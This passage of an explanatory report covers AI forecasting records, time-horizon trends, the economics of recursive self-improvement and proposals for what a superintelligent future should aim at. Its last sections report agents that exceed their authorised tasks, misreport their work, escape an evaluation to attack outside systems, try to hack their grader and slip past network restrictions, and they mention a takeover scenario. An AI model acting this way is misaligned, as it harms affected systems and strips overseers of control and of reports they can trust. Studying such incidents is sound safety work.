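| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The SWE-bench prediction looks worse than it was. OpenAI later audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so a programmer who solved every problem correctly might have scored about 84%.

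The overall figure of 65% depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category so that computing power would not dominate, and got between 58% and 66%. When they counted every prediction equally, the average was 75% and the median 84%. They preferred the lower figure because they thought computing power was less informative about how soon powerful AI would arrive.

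The grade for time horizons depends on the choice of forecast. AI models' time horizons on coding tasks grew at 66% of the pace on the graph the team originally shared, but that graph contained an error. They grew at 104% of the pace in a central forecast from the team's model.

The scenario did badly on "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. After it came out, the research nonprofit METR published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. Lifland and Kokotajlo then lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of that year was only about as high as the scenario's starting point. Replying to a review on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said the low score came mostly from this revision rather than slow growth since then. He added that revenue had moved further ahead of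 the forecast and valuations had roughly caught up.

Most of the qualitative predictions were correct. In the scenario, companies advertise AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, as personal assistants, but the agents struggle to attract many users. More specialised agents are unreliable but start to change how programmers work. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged these predictions broadly correct. They admitted that it was easy to predict that AI companies would write documents setting out how their models should behave, since companies were already doing so.

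They were less sure about the claim that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when a chatbot told a user to die. In July 2025 Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had asked it. People who grade their own predictions can be generous with claims like this. One reader complained that the two had described the race between companies as closer than predicted without saying which company was ahead.

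Applying the grading to the scenario's calendar moves its dates later. "AI 2027", published in April 2025, placed the advance from full automation of coding to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from publication to January 2027 become about 32, and the 32 months to December 2027 become about 49, so the advance would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, which moved the 65% version to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

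This calculation assumes that the scenario slows by the same factor throughout. But people still did most AI research in 2025, while the scenario's later events depend on AI doing it, so the first nine months are weak evidence about the timing of those events.

### How far a trend in time horizons carries

METR measures time horizons by giving AI models software tasks that skilled people have also been timed doing. It fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to how long the tasks take people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

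In METR's January figures, the time horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time at roughly four months. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and extends each rate for two years, counting 40 hours as a working week.

| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Resulting horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 290 times | About 4,600 hours, or more than two years' work |
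| 4 months | 64 times | About 1,000 hours, or six months' work |
| 196 days | About 13 times | About 210 hours, or five weeks' work |

An error in the doubling time matters far more than an error in the starting point. In March 2026, a correction to METR's method cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. With a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% cut delays every later milestone by about a month. But going from a 16-hour horizon to a 1,000-hour one takes about a year and a half at the fastest rate in the table and more than three years at the slowest.

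The fastest rate also rests on only two years of data. Under Farmer and Lafond's simple formula for cost curves, when a forecast extends two years of data for another two years, misestimating the trend contributes as much to the error as new shocks do.

METR also warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes nearly all of them, METR can't tell at what task length its success rate would fall to 50%. So a smooth trend can continue for years, but nobody can confirm it without building and timing much longer tasks. Even a reliable measurement would cover mainly software work, and the model would still fail half the tasks of the measured length.

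### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts considerably. When "AI 2027" appeared, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028. In December 2025 the project published a new model that predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, partly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

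In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier. In a November post subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

These dates are for different milestones, so they don't form a single series. They still show that the same group became less confident about an early intelligence explosion and then more confident again within about a year and a half. Changing a forecast in response to new evidence is reasonable, but a date that moves by years in a few months should have a wide margin of error.

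Other forecasters give later dates, or none. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gave a chance of 60% or more that AI research without human involvement would happen by the end of 2028. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he had reached this view reluctantly. Metaculus's list of questions in July 2026 gave dates for two versions of general AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute published its panel's estimates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

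| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that could build its successor without people | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
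| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

Different definitions account for part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. A superhuman AI researcher only has to be good at AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI has to outdo the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, including teacher and judge. For Metaculus, the first general AI system must be able to assemble a complicated model car, among other conditions. A person could without contradiction expect AI to automate AI research in 2027 but fall short of the other two standards for many years.

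The institute's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. Someone who held both median views would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050.

People who forecast the same thing still disagree. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Benchmark results can help settle that disagreement. But people can expect the same scores and still give different dates, because some think benchmarks reveal less about real abilities. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize. The two might agree on every benchmark result for the next two years without getting any closer on dates.

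Observers also disagree about what the use of AI in AI research means. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes some who see it as the start of the feedback loop that I. J. Good predicted, and others who compare it to replacing paper with spreadsheets. Differing definitions add to the disagreement here, too. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) found that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, which has already happened, while others require faster-than-exponential growth or full autonomy.

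### Whether AI's contribution to AI research compounds

An intelligence explosion is especially hard to forecast because the existing trends come from years when people did nearly all the research. If AI's contribution compounds, progress will outpace those trends, but if it doesn't, AI can take over much of the research without causing an explosion. Experts were already divided in 2023, when 53% of machine learning researchers in a survey cited by the Future of Life Institute gave at least even odds that a feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

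In September 2026, nine economists tried to calculate what such a loop requires. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. It studies a less extreme possibility, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even with a fixed number of researchers and fixed computing power.

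They describe each link in the loop by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The model uses four of them:

- *a* is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the rate at which researchers improve them.
- *d* is the effect of research effort on that rate.
- *e* is the effect of AI capabilities on research effort.
- *c* is the effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities.

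Progress on algorithms accelerates by itself if *a* + *d* × *e* × *c* is greater than 1. Without help from AI, *a* alone would have to exceed 1, and studies of industries from farming to computer chips have found it well below that. If *a* is 0.4, for example, the loop through AI has to contribute more than 0.6. When *a* is below 1, the condition is equivalent to

[*d* / (1 − *a*)] × *e* × *c* > 1.

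Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first factor, the return to research, at about 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. They estimate *c* at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. So *e* has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

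Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence about *e*, so they made a rough estimate. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. By April 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting that it made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points on the index over roughly this period, so a fourfold gain spread evenly is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). An average of 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain. The researchers conclude that AI progress is probably not in a self-sustaining acceleration yet, but that the feedback is getting stronger.

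The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high, which supports their conclusion. But an average over 16 points is weak evidence about the latest ones. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, it would have averaged about 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year, not threefold. If research effort still triples each year, that would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, which is less than their own estimate of the actual gain. If companies' research effort has grown much faster than threefold, the threshold rises again. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for ruling an acceleration in or out.

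An acceleration could also begin and then stop. Suppose two steps in training a model each use half of the computation. If AI makes one of them need almost none, the total falls by about half, and improving that step further saves almost nothing. Algorithms might also improve so far that companies lack the computing power to use them. Or AI might get much better at work that a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics, while improving slowly elsewhere. Two of the economists wrote for METR that the evidence for any of these bottlenecks was not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

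Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Clark, published their paper later the same month. They focus on what would happen after AI had taken over all the research. Acceleration would then depend on whether *r*, the return to research, was above 1. The central estimates they cite, 1.2 to 1.9, come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill and are higher than the value of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues assume. Chan and colleagues calculate that even today's pace of efficiency gains would make a fully automated workforce a hundred times larger within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

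They too think productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, though they expect newer systems to be getting close. They consider the evidence on computing power mixed. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as training runs grow, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion. But researchers may be able to learn enough from small experiments. Olson (2026) reported on the paper for Axios in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. She wrote that AI models able to automate their own improvement "will create" an explosion, then noted that the researchers called it far from certain.

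Both papers ask companies for the same missing information, above all how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but outsiders can't calculate how much this added to its research effort without knowing how large the share now is.

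Forecasts of an explosion that seem contradictory may be compatible because they are about different events. In a METR study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that growth in effective computing power (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) would triple in speed by 2029. Clark's 60% is for whether AI could build its successor without people. Even if an AI could do that, a company might not let it, and if one did, growth might still not triple in speed.

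### What the record leaves out

Most of these forecasts concern dates, abilities or rates of progress, not what a superintelligence would try to do. "AI 2027" is the main exception. In one of its two endings, AI systems with goals of their own take control and kill nearly everyone. In the other, people slow AI development and keep control. It is too early to check either ending, and good forecasts of revenue and coding ability don't show that someone can predict an AI's goals.

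Even the scenario's near-term claims about AI goals are hard to score. In the scenario, researchers in late 2025 cannot tell whether a model is committed to honesty or has only learned to be honest about things they can check. A reader commented on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned "until something goes properly wrong".

In the AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction".

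## 2004 to 2026: proposals for where to go

Since 2004, writers have proposed three kinds of answers to where AI should lead. Some writers name an end state or a method for finding one. Others want to keep many good futures possible and choose among them later. The least ambitious try only to avoid the worst outcomes. All of these proposals depend on forecasts, though of very different things.

### Naming an end state

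The most direct approach is to describe possible futures and ask people which they want. Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* set out 12, which differ mostly in who ends up in charge. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a line or two.

| Situation | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| A superintelligence is in charge and people survive | A dictator enforces strict rules that most people accept; a protector makes people happy so discreetly that many doubt it exists; a gatekeeper only prevents a second superintelligence; a zookeeper keeps some miserable humans |
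| People control a superintelligence | An "enslaved god" produces enormous wealth and technology |
| No single ruler | People and other minds live in peace, either by respecting property rights or by abolishing property |
| AI replaces people | AIs get rid of humanity, or succeed it so gently that people regard them as worthy descendants |
| Nobody builds a superintelligence | A surveillance state bans the research; society gives up modern technology; humanity destroys itself first |

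Tegmark then invited the public to choose. The Future of Life Institute published the first 14,866 responses, which covered whether people wanted superintelligence at all, who should control it, what a future civilisation should strive for and which of the 12 scenarios they preferred. The respondents were volunteers who had come across a survey promoting a book about AI, so we can't infer from their answers what humanity wants, even though a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. Their disagreement about the role of humans is still informative, because even people who shared an interest in AI wanted different things.

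Short descriptions also leave out much of what would make a future good or bad. Whether the "enslaved god" leads to a paradise or a tyranny depends on the people who control it. And if a protector hid itself well enough, people couldn't tell whether they were living in the future they had chosen. To choose well from the list, someone would have to predict what life in each future would be like and whether it would last. Forecasters have been worse at predicting such things than at predicting what technology will be able to do.

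Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the research organisation Forethought's "Better Futures" essays, that even a materially abundant future could be a moral catastrophe, and that a truly good one is a narrow target. Suppose that a society has to get five moral questions right, such as how to treat digital minds, and that a mistake on any one of them ruins the result. If it has an independent 70% chance of getting each right, its chance of getting all five is about 17%. The target is much wider if each mistake only makes the future somewhat worse, and whether a mistake would do that or ruin the future is itself a moral question. MacAskill, a philosopher, told 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast, that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

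### Extrapolating what people want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to define the end state without describing it. He proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on that. He started with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision, but giving him box B would respect what Yudkowsky called his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

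For humanity as a whole, the AI would ask what people would want if they

- knew more, as Fred would if he had looked inside the boxes;
- thought faster, and so noticed better ways of getting what they want;
- were more like the people they wish they were;
- had "grown up farther together", influencing one another instead of each reasoning alone.

The third condition excludes desires that people would disown. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. His volition would not include the murder.

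The AI in Yudkowsky's proposal would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and it would weigh how strong and settled those wishes were as well as how many people held them. A weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and settled preference of 10%. Yudkowsky gave no formula, but if the weak preference counted for a tenth as much per person, the totals would be 0.06 and 0.10. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today but a better reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

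Yudkowsky wanted a procedure instead of a list of principles because the programmers might be wrong about morality, as defenders of slavery were, and a list would preserve their mistakes. He also thought programmers deserved no more say than anyone else. He imagined unusually careful al-Qaeda programmers asking what advice they would give an atheist American writing the same program. If they told him to follow the Qur'an, he would ignore them. But they could advise him not to trust his present opinions and to take everyone's extrapolated wishes into account, which he would also want them to do.

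LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives two main problems with the procedure: it would be extremely hard to build, and human values may not converge. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends it only to developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target, a condition no developer meets.

Yudkowsky declared the essay obsolete within two days of writing it. He had confused a procedure for starting the process with a description of a nice place to live. The starting procedure need not be perfect, because the AI would use it to work out what procedure people would prefer and could then replace it. He now worried that his rules about how much agreement the AI needed would make a poor starting procedure too hard to replace. But he admitted that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final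 procedures, each best by its own standard, in which case the programmers would have a large say in the outcome.

The proposal also moves the forecasting from people to the AI, which has to predict what billions of people would want if they were wiser. That condition never comes true, so nobody could score the prediction as they score forecasts of rain. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He wasn't sure this would be necessary, and he thought it would be hard to set up safely.

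People might also want to remain in control more than they want almost anything else. A superintelligence that ran the world on their behalf would then be acting against their wishes, however kindly it ruled. Yudkowsky's reply was that if people's extrapolated wishes opposed the arrangement, the system should replace itself with something they preferred or shut itself down. This would protect people only if the system was right about what they wanted and acted on it, and nobody knows how to guarantee either.

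### Keeping options open

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, and MacAskill proposed that people should do this growing up themselves, instead of having a machine predict what they would want if they were wiser. In Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), humanity first reduces the risk of its own destruction to a low level. It then enters a "long reflection", which might last for centuries, to work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything it can't undo.

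The main difficulty is that everybody has to wait, because one group that built a superintelligence for its own purposes could end the reflection for everyone else. Some authority would have to be strong enough to stop such a group but restrained enough not to dictate the conclusions. If the arrangement had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down each year, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. If the yearly chance were one in ten thousand, that would rise to about 90%. The proposal therefore depends on a forecast of how stable a new kind of institution would be over a period much longer than any for which people have scored forecasts.

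In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) argues that almost nobody has offered a positive vision of the world after superintelligence. He proposes "viatopia", which the essay on Forethought's website defines as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". In such a society, the risk of extinction would be very low, many moral views could flourish and people would make major decisions after careful thought. Viatopia generalises the earlier idea of the long reflection, which would be one way to organise such a society.

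In an interview with Rob Wiblin in February 2026, MacAskill compared this to the convention that wrote the United States Constitution. He said the delegates left room for experiment by settling on a process for making decisions instead of an outcome. But a process can have a bad outcome built into it, as this one did when the delegates protected slavery, which took a civil war to end.

Judging whether a society is "on track" also requires a forecast. People can recognise a viatopia without knowing the final destination, but they need to know which institutions tend to lead to good destinations, and they disagree about this. MacAskill told Wiblin that many people who worry about extinction favour a strong concentration of power, because a few actors might get humanity through a dangerous period more safely than many. MacAskill favours spreading power because he expects any single ruler to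 have mistaken moral views. The people who rise to supreme power have also often been cruel, and they no longer have equals who would argue with them.

For that reason he would prefer several democracies building superintelligence together to the United States building it alone. He thinks one democracy might well become authoritarian during this period, but five would be unlikely to do so together. If each had an independent 20% chance, the chance that all five did would be about 0.03%. But the chance that at least one did would be about 67%, so the agreement would have to prevent any one member from seizing the technology. The risks also might not be independent, because the same crisis could push several countries toward authoritarianism.

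Keeping options open also requires some early decisions. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The paper estimates that AI's total research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year once it had matched that of humans. Human thought and institutions would not speed up as much. If the events of the last century had happened in ten years, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that if the decision had been made within 24 hours, it would have been quite different and much riskier.

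One could hope to leave such problems to an aligned superintelligence. The paper gives two reasons why this won't always work. Some problems, such as new biological weapons, may arrive before the superintelligence does. Some solutions also work only in advance. Countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will be ahead, for example, but the eventual winner would have little reason to agree. The paper recommends starting now on several things:

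- spreading data centres and the supply chain for advanced chips across democracies;
- making the people who control AI development more accountable;
- building AI tools that help groups make decisions;
- removing rules that needlessly prevent governments from using such tools;
- designing institutions for the rights of digital beings and for property claims in space;
- helping more people understand what an intelligence explosion would involve.

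These proposals depend on a baseline forecast of very fast progress, but most, such as better decision-making tools, would be useful even if progress were slow. Property law for space is riskier, because people would be writing rules for an economy they can't picture, and owners tend to defend whatever rules they start with. A law intended to prevent a scramble for resources could close off options that its drafters wanted to keep.

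### Avoiding the worst

The physicist Michael Nielsen, who in 1998 listed physical limits that a superintelligence would face, thinks the first task is to survive what it discovers. *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026) begins with Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The bomb's designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not react. In 1946, physicists had correctly concluded that such a bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere. Nielsen is glad that the mistake was about the lithium and not about the atmosphere.

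Nielsen argues that any deep understanding of nature can do great harm as well as great good, and that superintelligence could produce such understanding ten or a hundred times faster. He thinks making the AI itself well behaved would not be enough. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a biological AI model, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. But they released the model openly, and Nielsen is nearly certain that others could quickly remove this protection by training the model further.

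Nielsen compares aligned AI to a match that can't start dangerous fires. Societies have made buildings harder to burn, written fire codes and trained people to respond, rather than making matches safe. By 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. Nielsen wants to increase this "supply of safety" for other dangers. Companies supply safety when its absence quickly and visibly harms their own customers. Airline deaths per passenger, for example, have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. Companies do much less about harms that appear decades later or fall on other people, such as those from asbestos and air pollution.

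Nielsen doesn't think anyone can solve this problem once and for all. Even if AIs replaced humanity, they would have to worry about their own successors. He admits nobody yet has a convincing programme for the whole task. He expects it to involve surveillance, which gives power to whoever does the watching, and he hopes for systems that limit this power by design. For example, some researchers are working on ways to screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences without decrypting the orders.

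This approach requires no agreement about the best future, but people still have to predict which discoveries could be catastrophic and whether the defences would hold. Popper's argument about new knowledge applies here, because nobody can list the dangerous technologies that a superintelligence would find. Even the outstanding scientists who designed the Castle Bravo bomb underestimated its yield.

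Another way to avoid the worst is to develop AI only as an obedient tool, and to stop before it can carry out long plans by itself, replace human researchers or improve its own design. People would go further only after someone had proved that a more powerful system would keep the right goals. But nobody knows exactly where these thresholds lie, and developers might not learn they had crossed one until it was too late to go back.

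Avoiding both extinction and dictatorship would still leave a great deal undecided, because the world could still be the moral catastrophe amid abundance that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe.

### Whether there is a "we"

All these writers speak of what "we" want, but critics doubt that "we" share a single preference. Jaan Tallinn told the online magazine Edge that humanity does not know what it really wants from the long-term future. Billions of people have conflicting interests, and somebody also has to decide how much animals count. He said that by "we" he often means humanity, but in a narrower sense the people who develop, fund and regulate technology.

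The problem is worse than ordinary disagreement. Suppose three equal groups rank three of Tegmark's futures: one with property rights, one without property and one without modern technology.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Property rights | No property | No modern technology |
| B | No property | No modern technology | Property rights |
| C | No modern technology | Property rights | No property |

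Two out of three groups prefer property rights to no property, two prefer no property to no modern technology, and two prefer no modern technology to property rights. Each group has clear preferences, but whichever future people choose, a majority would prefer another. More information would help only if it changed what some of the groups want.

One reply is that people can agree on a few things without agreeing on everything. Arbital's example is that nearly everyone would prefer not to be turned into paperclips. Yudkowsky's AI would act on that agreement and leave contested questions alone. MacAskill's approach requires even less agreement, because if many groups keep some power, they don't all have to want the same future.

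Neither reply settles who belongs to the group. Yudkowsky would begin with everyone alive today and let them decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. He conceded that somebody must first decide to hand the decisions to humanity. MacAskill told Wiblin that a handful of AI companies currently decide how their systems behave when instructions leave room for judgment. The practical danger is that a few people will choose a direction for everyone while presenting it as a shared choice.

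### Popper's case for small reforms

Popper's objection to designing whole societies predates the proposals to design one around a superintelligence. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), and again in *The Poverty of Historicism*, he argued that reformers should attack the worst existing evils one at a time instead of rebuilding society to fit an ideal. A government that changes everything at once can't correct its mistakes as it could if it changed one thing at a time, because nobody can tell which change caused which result. Rebuilding a whole society also takes a great deal of power, and people with that much power tend to silence complaints, which keeps them from learning what is going wrong.

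MacAskill accepts much of this. He told Wiblin that utopian plans have a bad record and soon look dystopian. But Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* calls it a mistake to solve problems only piecemeal. Someone who fixes each problem as it appears may miss a threat to humanity's existence, and nobody can learn from a disaster that kills everyone. Piecemeal reform also takes time. A government that needs five years to notice that a policy has failed gets 20 chances to correct it in a century, but only two if a century's changes happen in a decade.

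Popper's point about learning still applies to the remedy, because nobody has tested an institution for a world with superintelligence, and careful planning doesn't change that. His argument is strongest against plans that name an end state. It is weak against viatopia, which is meant to let people keep correcting their mistakes, and Nielsen's programme of reducing one danger after another is close to what Popper recommended. Reformers who follow Popper can also act before a catastrophe, since they can treat an unguarded stock of dangerous material as an existing evil. People still disagree about how much to build in advance against harms that nobody has yet seen.

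### Values that change on the way

Even if a group agreed today on where to go, it might want something else by the time it got there. Yudkowsky asked how Americans of 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000. Some would have welcomed the end of slavery, but even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and they might have vetoed that future if they could. He expects the far future to horrify us in some respects however well things go, so he hesitated to give a Last Judge the power to stop it.

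Yudkowsky's AI would try to predict how people's values will develop and act on its prediction, while the long reflection would let those values develop first. Both proposals assume that people can distinguish moral progress from corruption. We regard the change in values since 1800 as progress, but we judge it by the values it produced. People in a terrible future might be equally satisfied with the changes that led to it.

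AI makes this harder because it may influence the values by which people later judge it. MacAskill expects people to hand more and more of their decisions to AI advisers and thinks many will happily follow their advice. If a superintelligence persuaded everyone to want the future it was already building, their approval would be weak evidence that this future was good. MacAskill would like AI systems to help people reflect on their own values without promoting a particular moral view. This is a sensible aim, but an adviser will still influence people's conclusions by choosing which considerations to mention, even if it never recommends a conclusion.

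### Targets that nobody can describe

A good future might also involve possibilities for which people have no concepts. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, explores this by imagining that ants had somehow been able to make humans serve them. He assumes that the humans do what their instructions require, and asks whether the ants would be satisfied with the result. In a series of invented memoirs, each way of instructing the humans goes wrong:

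- If the humans perform only tasks that ants understand, they build bridges and fight anteaters but do nothing about a disease that kills whole colonies.
- If they can only give advice, they identify the fungus responsible but can't explain infection to an ant.
- If they can act only in ways that ants recognise, they lead infected ants away from the colony but aren't allowed to develop a fungicide.
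- If they must never alter an anthill, they turn other planets into defences for the ants, who never learn what a planet is.

In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood human knowledge. After much controversy, it decides that some ants would probably like to travel close to the speed of light. The council's approach is much like Yudkowsky's proposal. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand the choice would be a very different creature. Yudkowsky had seen part of this problem and wanted the AI to give much less weight to positive wishes that people's present selves would find incomprehensible.

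One reply is that a superintelligence may not be so far above us. Hanson argued in 1998 that people, unlike simpler animals, can handle abstract ideas, so with enough time and help they might understand whatever mattered. Conitzer considers a similar view but sees no reason to be confident in it, noting that people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum theory a century after physicists developed it. But physicists use the theory to make extremely accurate predictions, so people may be able to make good choices about something they can describe but not picture.

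Others might accept a future that uses only some of the possibilities, or trust a superintelligence to discover what is right. Conitzer thinks the second answer would be more comfortable if there are moral facts to discover, but asks whether people would accept a verdict that humanity should gradually die out and leave the universe to lizards. He doesn't conclude that the problem is hopeless, because computer scientists often find good enough solutions to problems they don't expect to solve efficiently in every case, and people might do the same here if they can avoid a race to build superintelligence.

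Conitzer's argument applies most strongly to proposals that name an end state and least to those that only rule something out. Ants couldn't have an opinion about spaceships, but they could want protection from anteaters. Even that wish can go wrong, as in another of the memoirs, where humans who get great satisfaction from killing anteaters breed them on enormous farms and release them next to the ant colonies.

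## 2023 to 2026: whether a chosen course can be held

People who agree on a target still have to build AI systems that pursue it. They also have to keep to the plan when rivals threaten to overtake them, and make the result last. Since 2023 developers have learned a good deal about building such systems, because they now train models that act on their own for hours at a time.

### How developers give a model its goals

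An AI company begins by training a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. The result can continue a threatening letter as readily as a polite one, so the company then trains it to behave in a particular way:

1. Staff write a specification of how the model should behave, such as whose instructions take priority and what it should refuse to do. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution.
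2. People or other AI models produce examples of behaviour that fits the specification, and the company trains the model to imitate them.
3. The model attempts many tasks, and a grader scores each attempt. Training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model that applies the specification, or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly.

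A specification affects the model only through training, unlike a program, which a computer executes directly. The model may therefore learn something that its developers never wrote down.

Suppose the specification requires an agent to ask before using an outside service, but the grader checks only whether the task is finished. If agents that ask finish 70% of their tasks and agents that don't ask finish 80%, training will favour not asking. The company can subtract a penalty for acting without permission, but only when the grader detects it. If the grader detects one violation in twenty, the penalty has to exceed the reward for two finished tasks to outweigh the advantage of not asking. A penalty that large might produce an agent that gives up easily or asks about everything.

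### Agents outside their instructions

OpenAI faced a trade-off of this kind in 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that during testing the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It had also become better at finishing difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that it showed less "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping short of completing a task. OpenAI shelved the release and began looking for the cause.

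The tests found the fault before the public had the model, but they don't help with agents that cause trouble before anyone decides whether to release them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them. He said similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

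On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training to work offline found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI detected the problem quickly but was slow to correct it. The delay mattered little because the agent did little with its access, but an agent trying to copy itself elsewhere might have succeeded before the run stopped.

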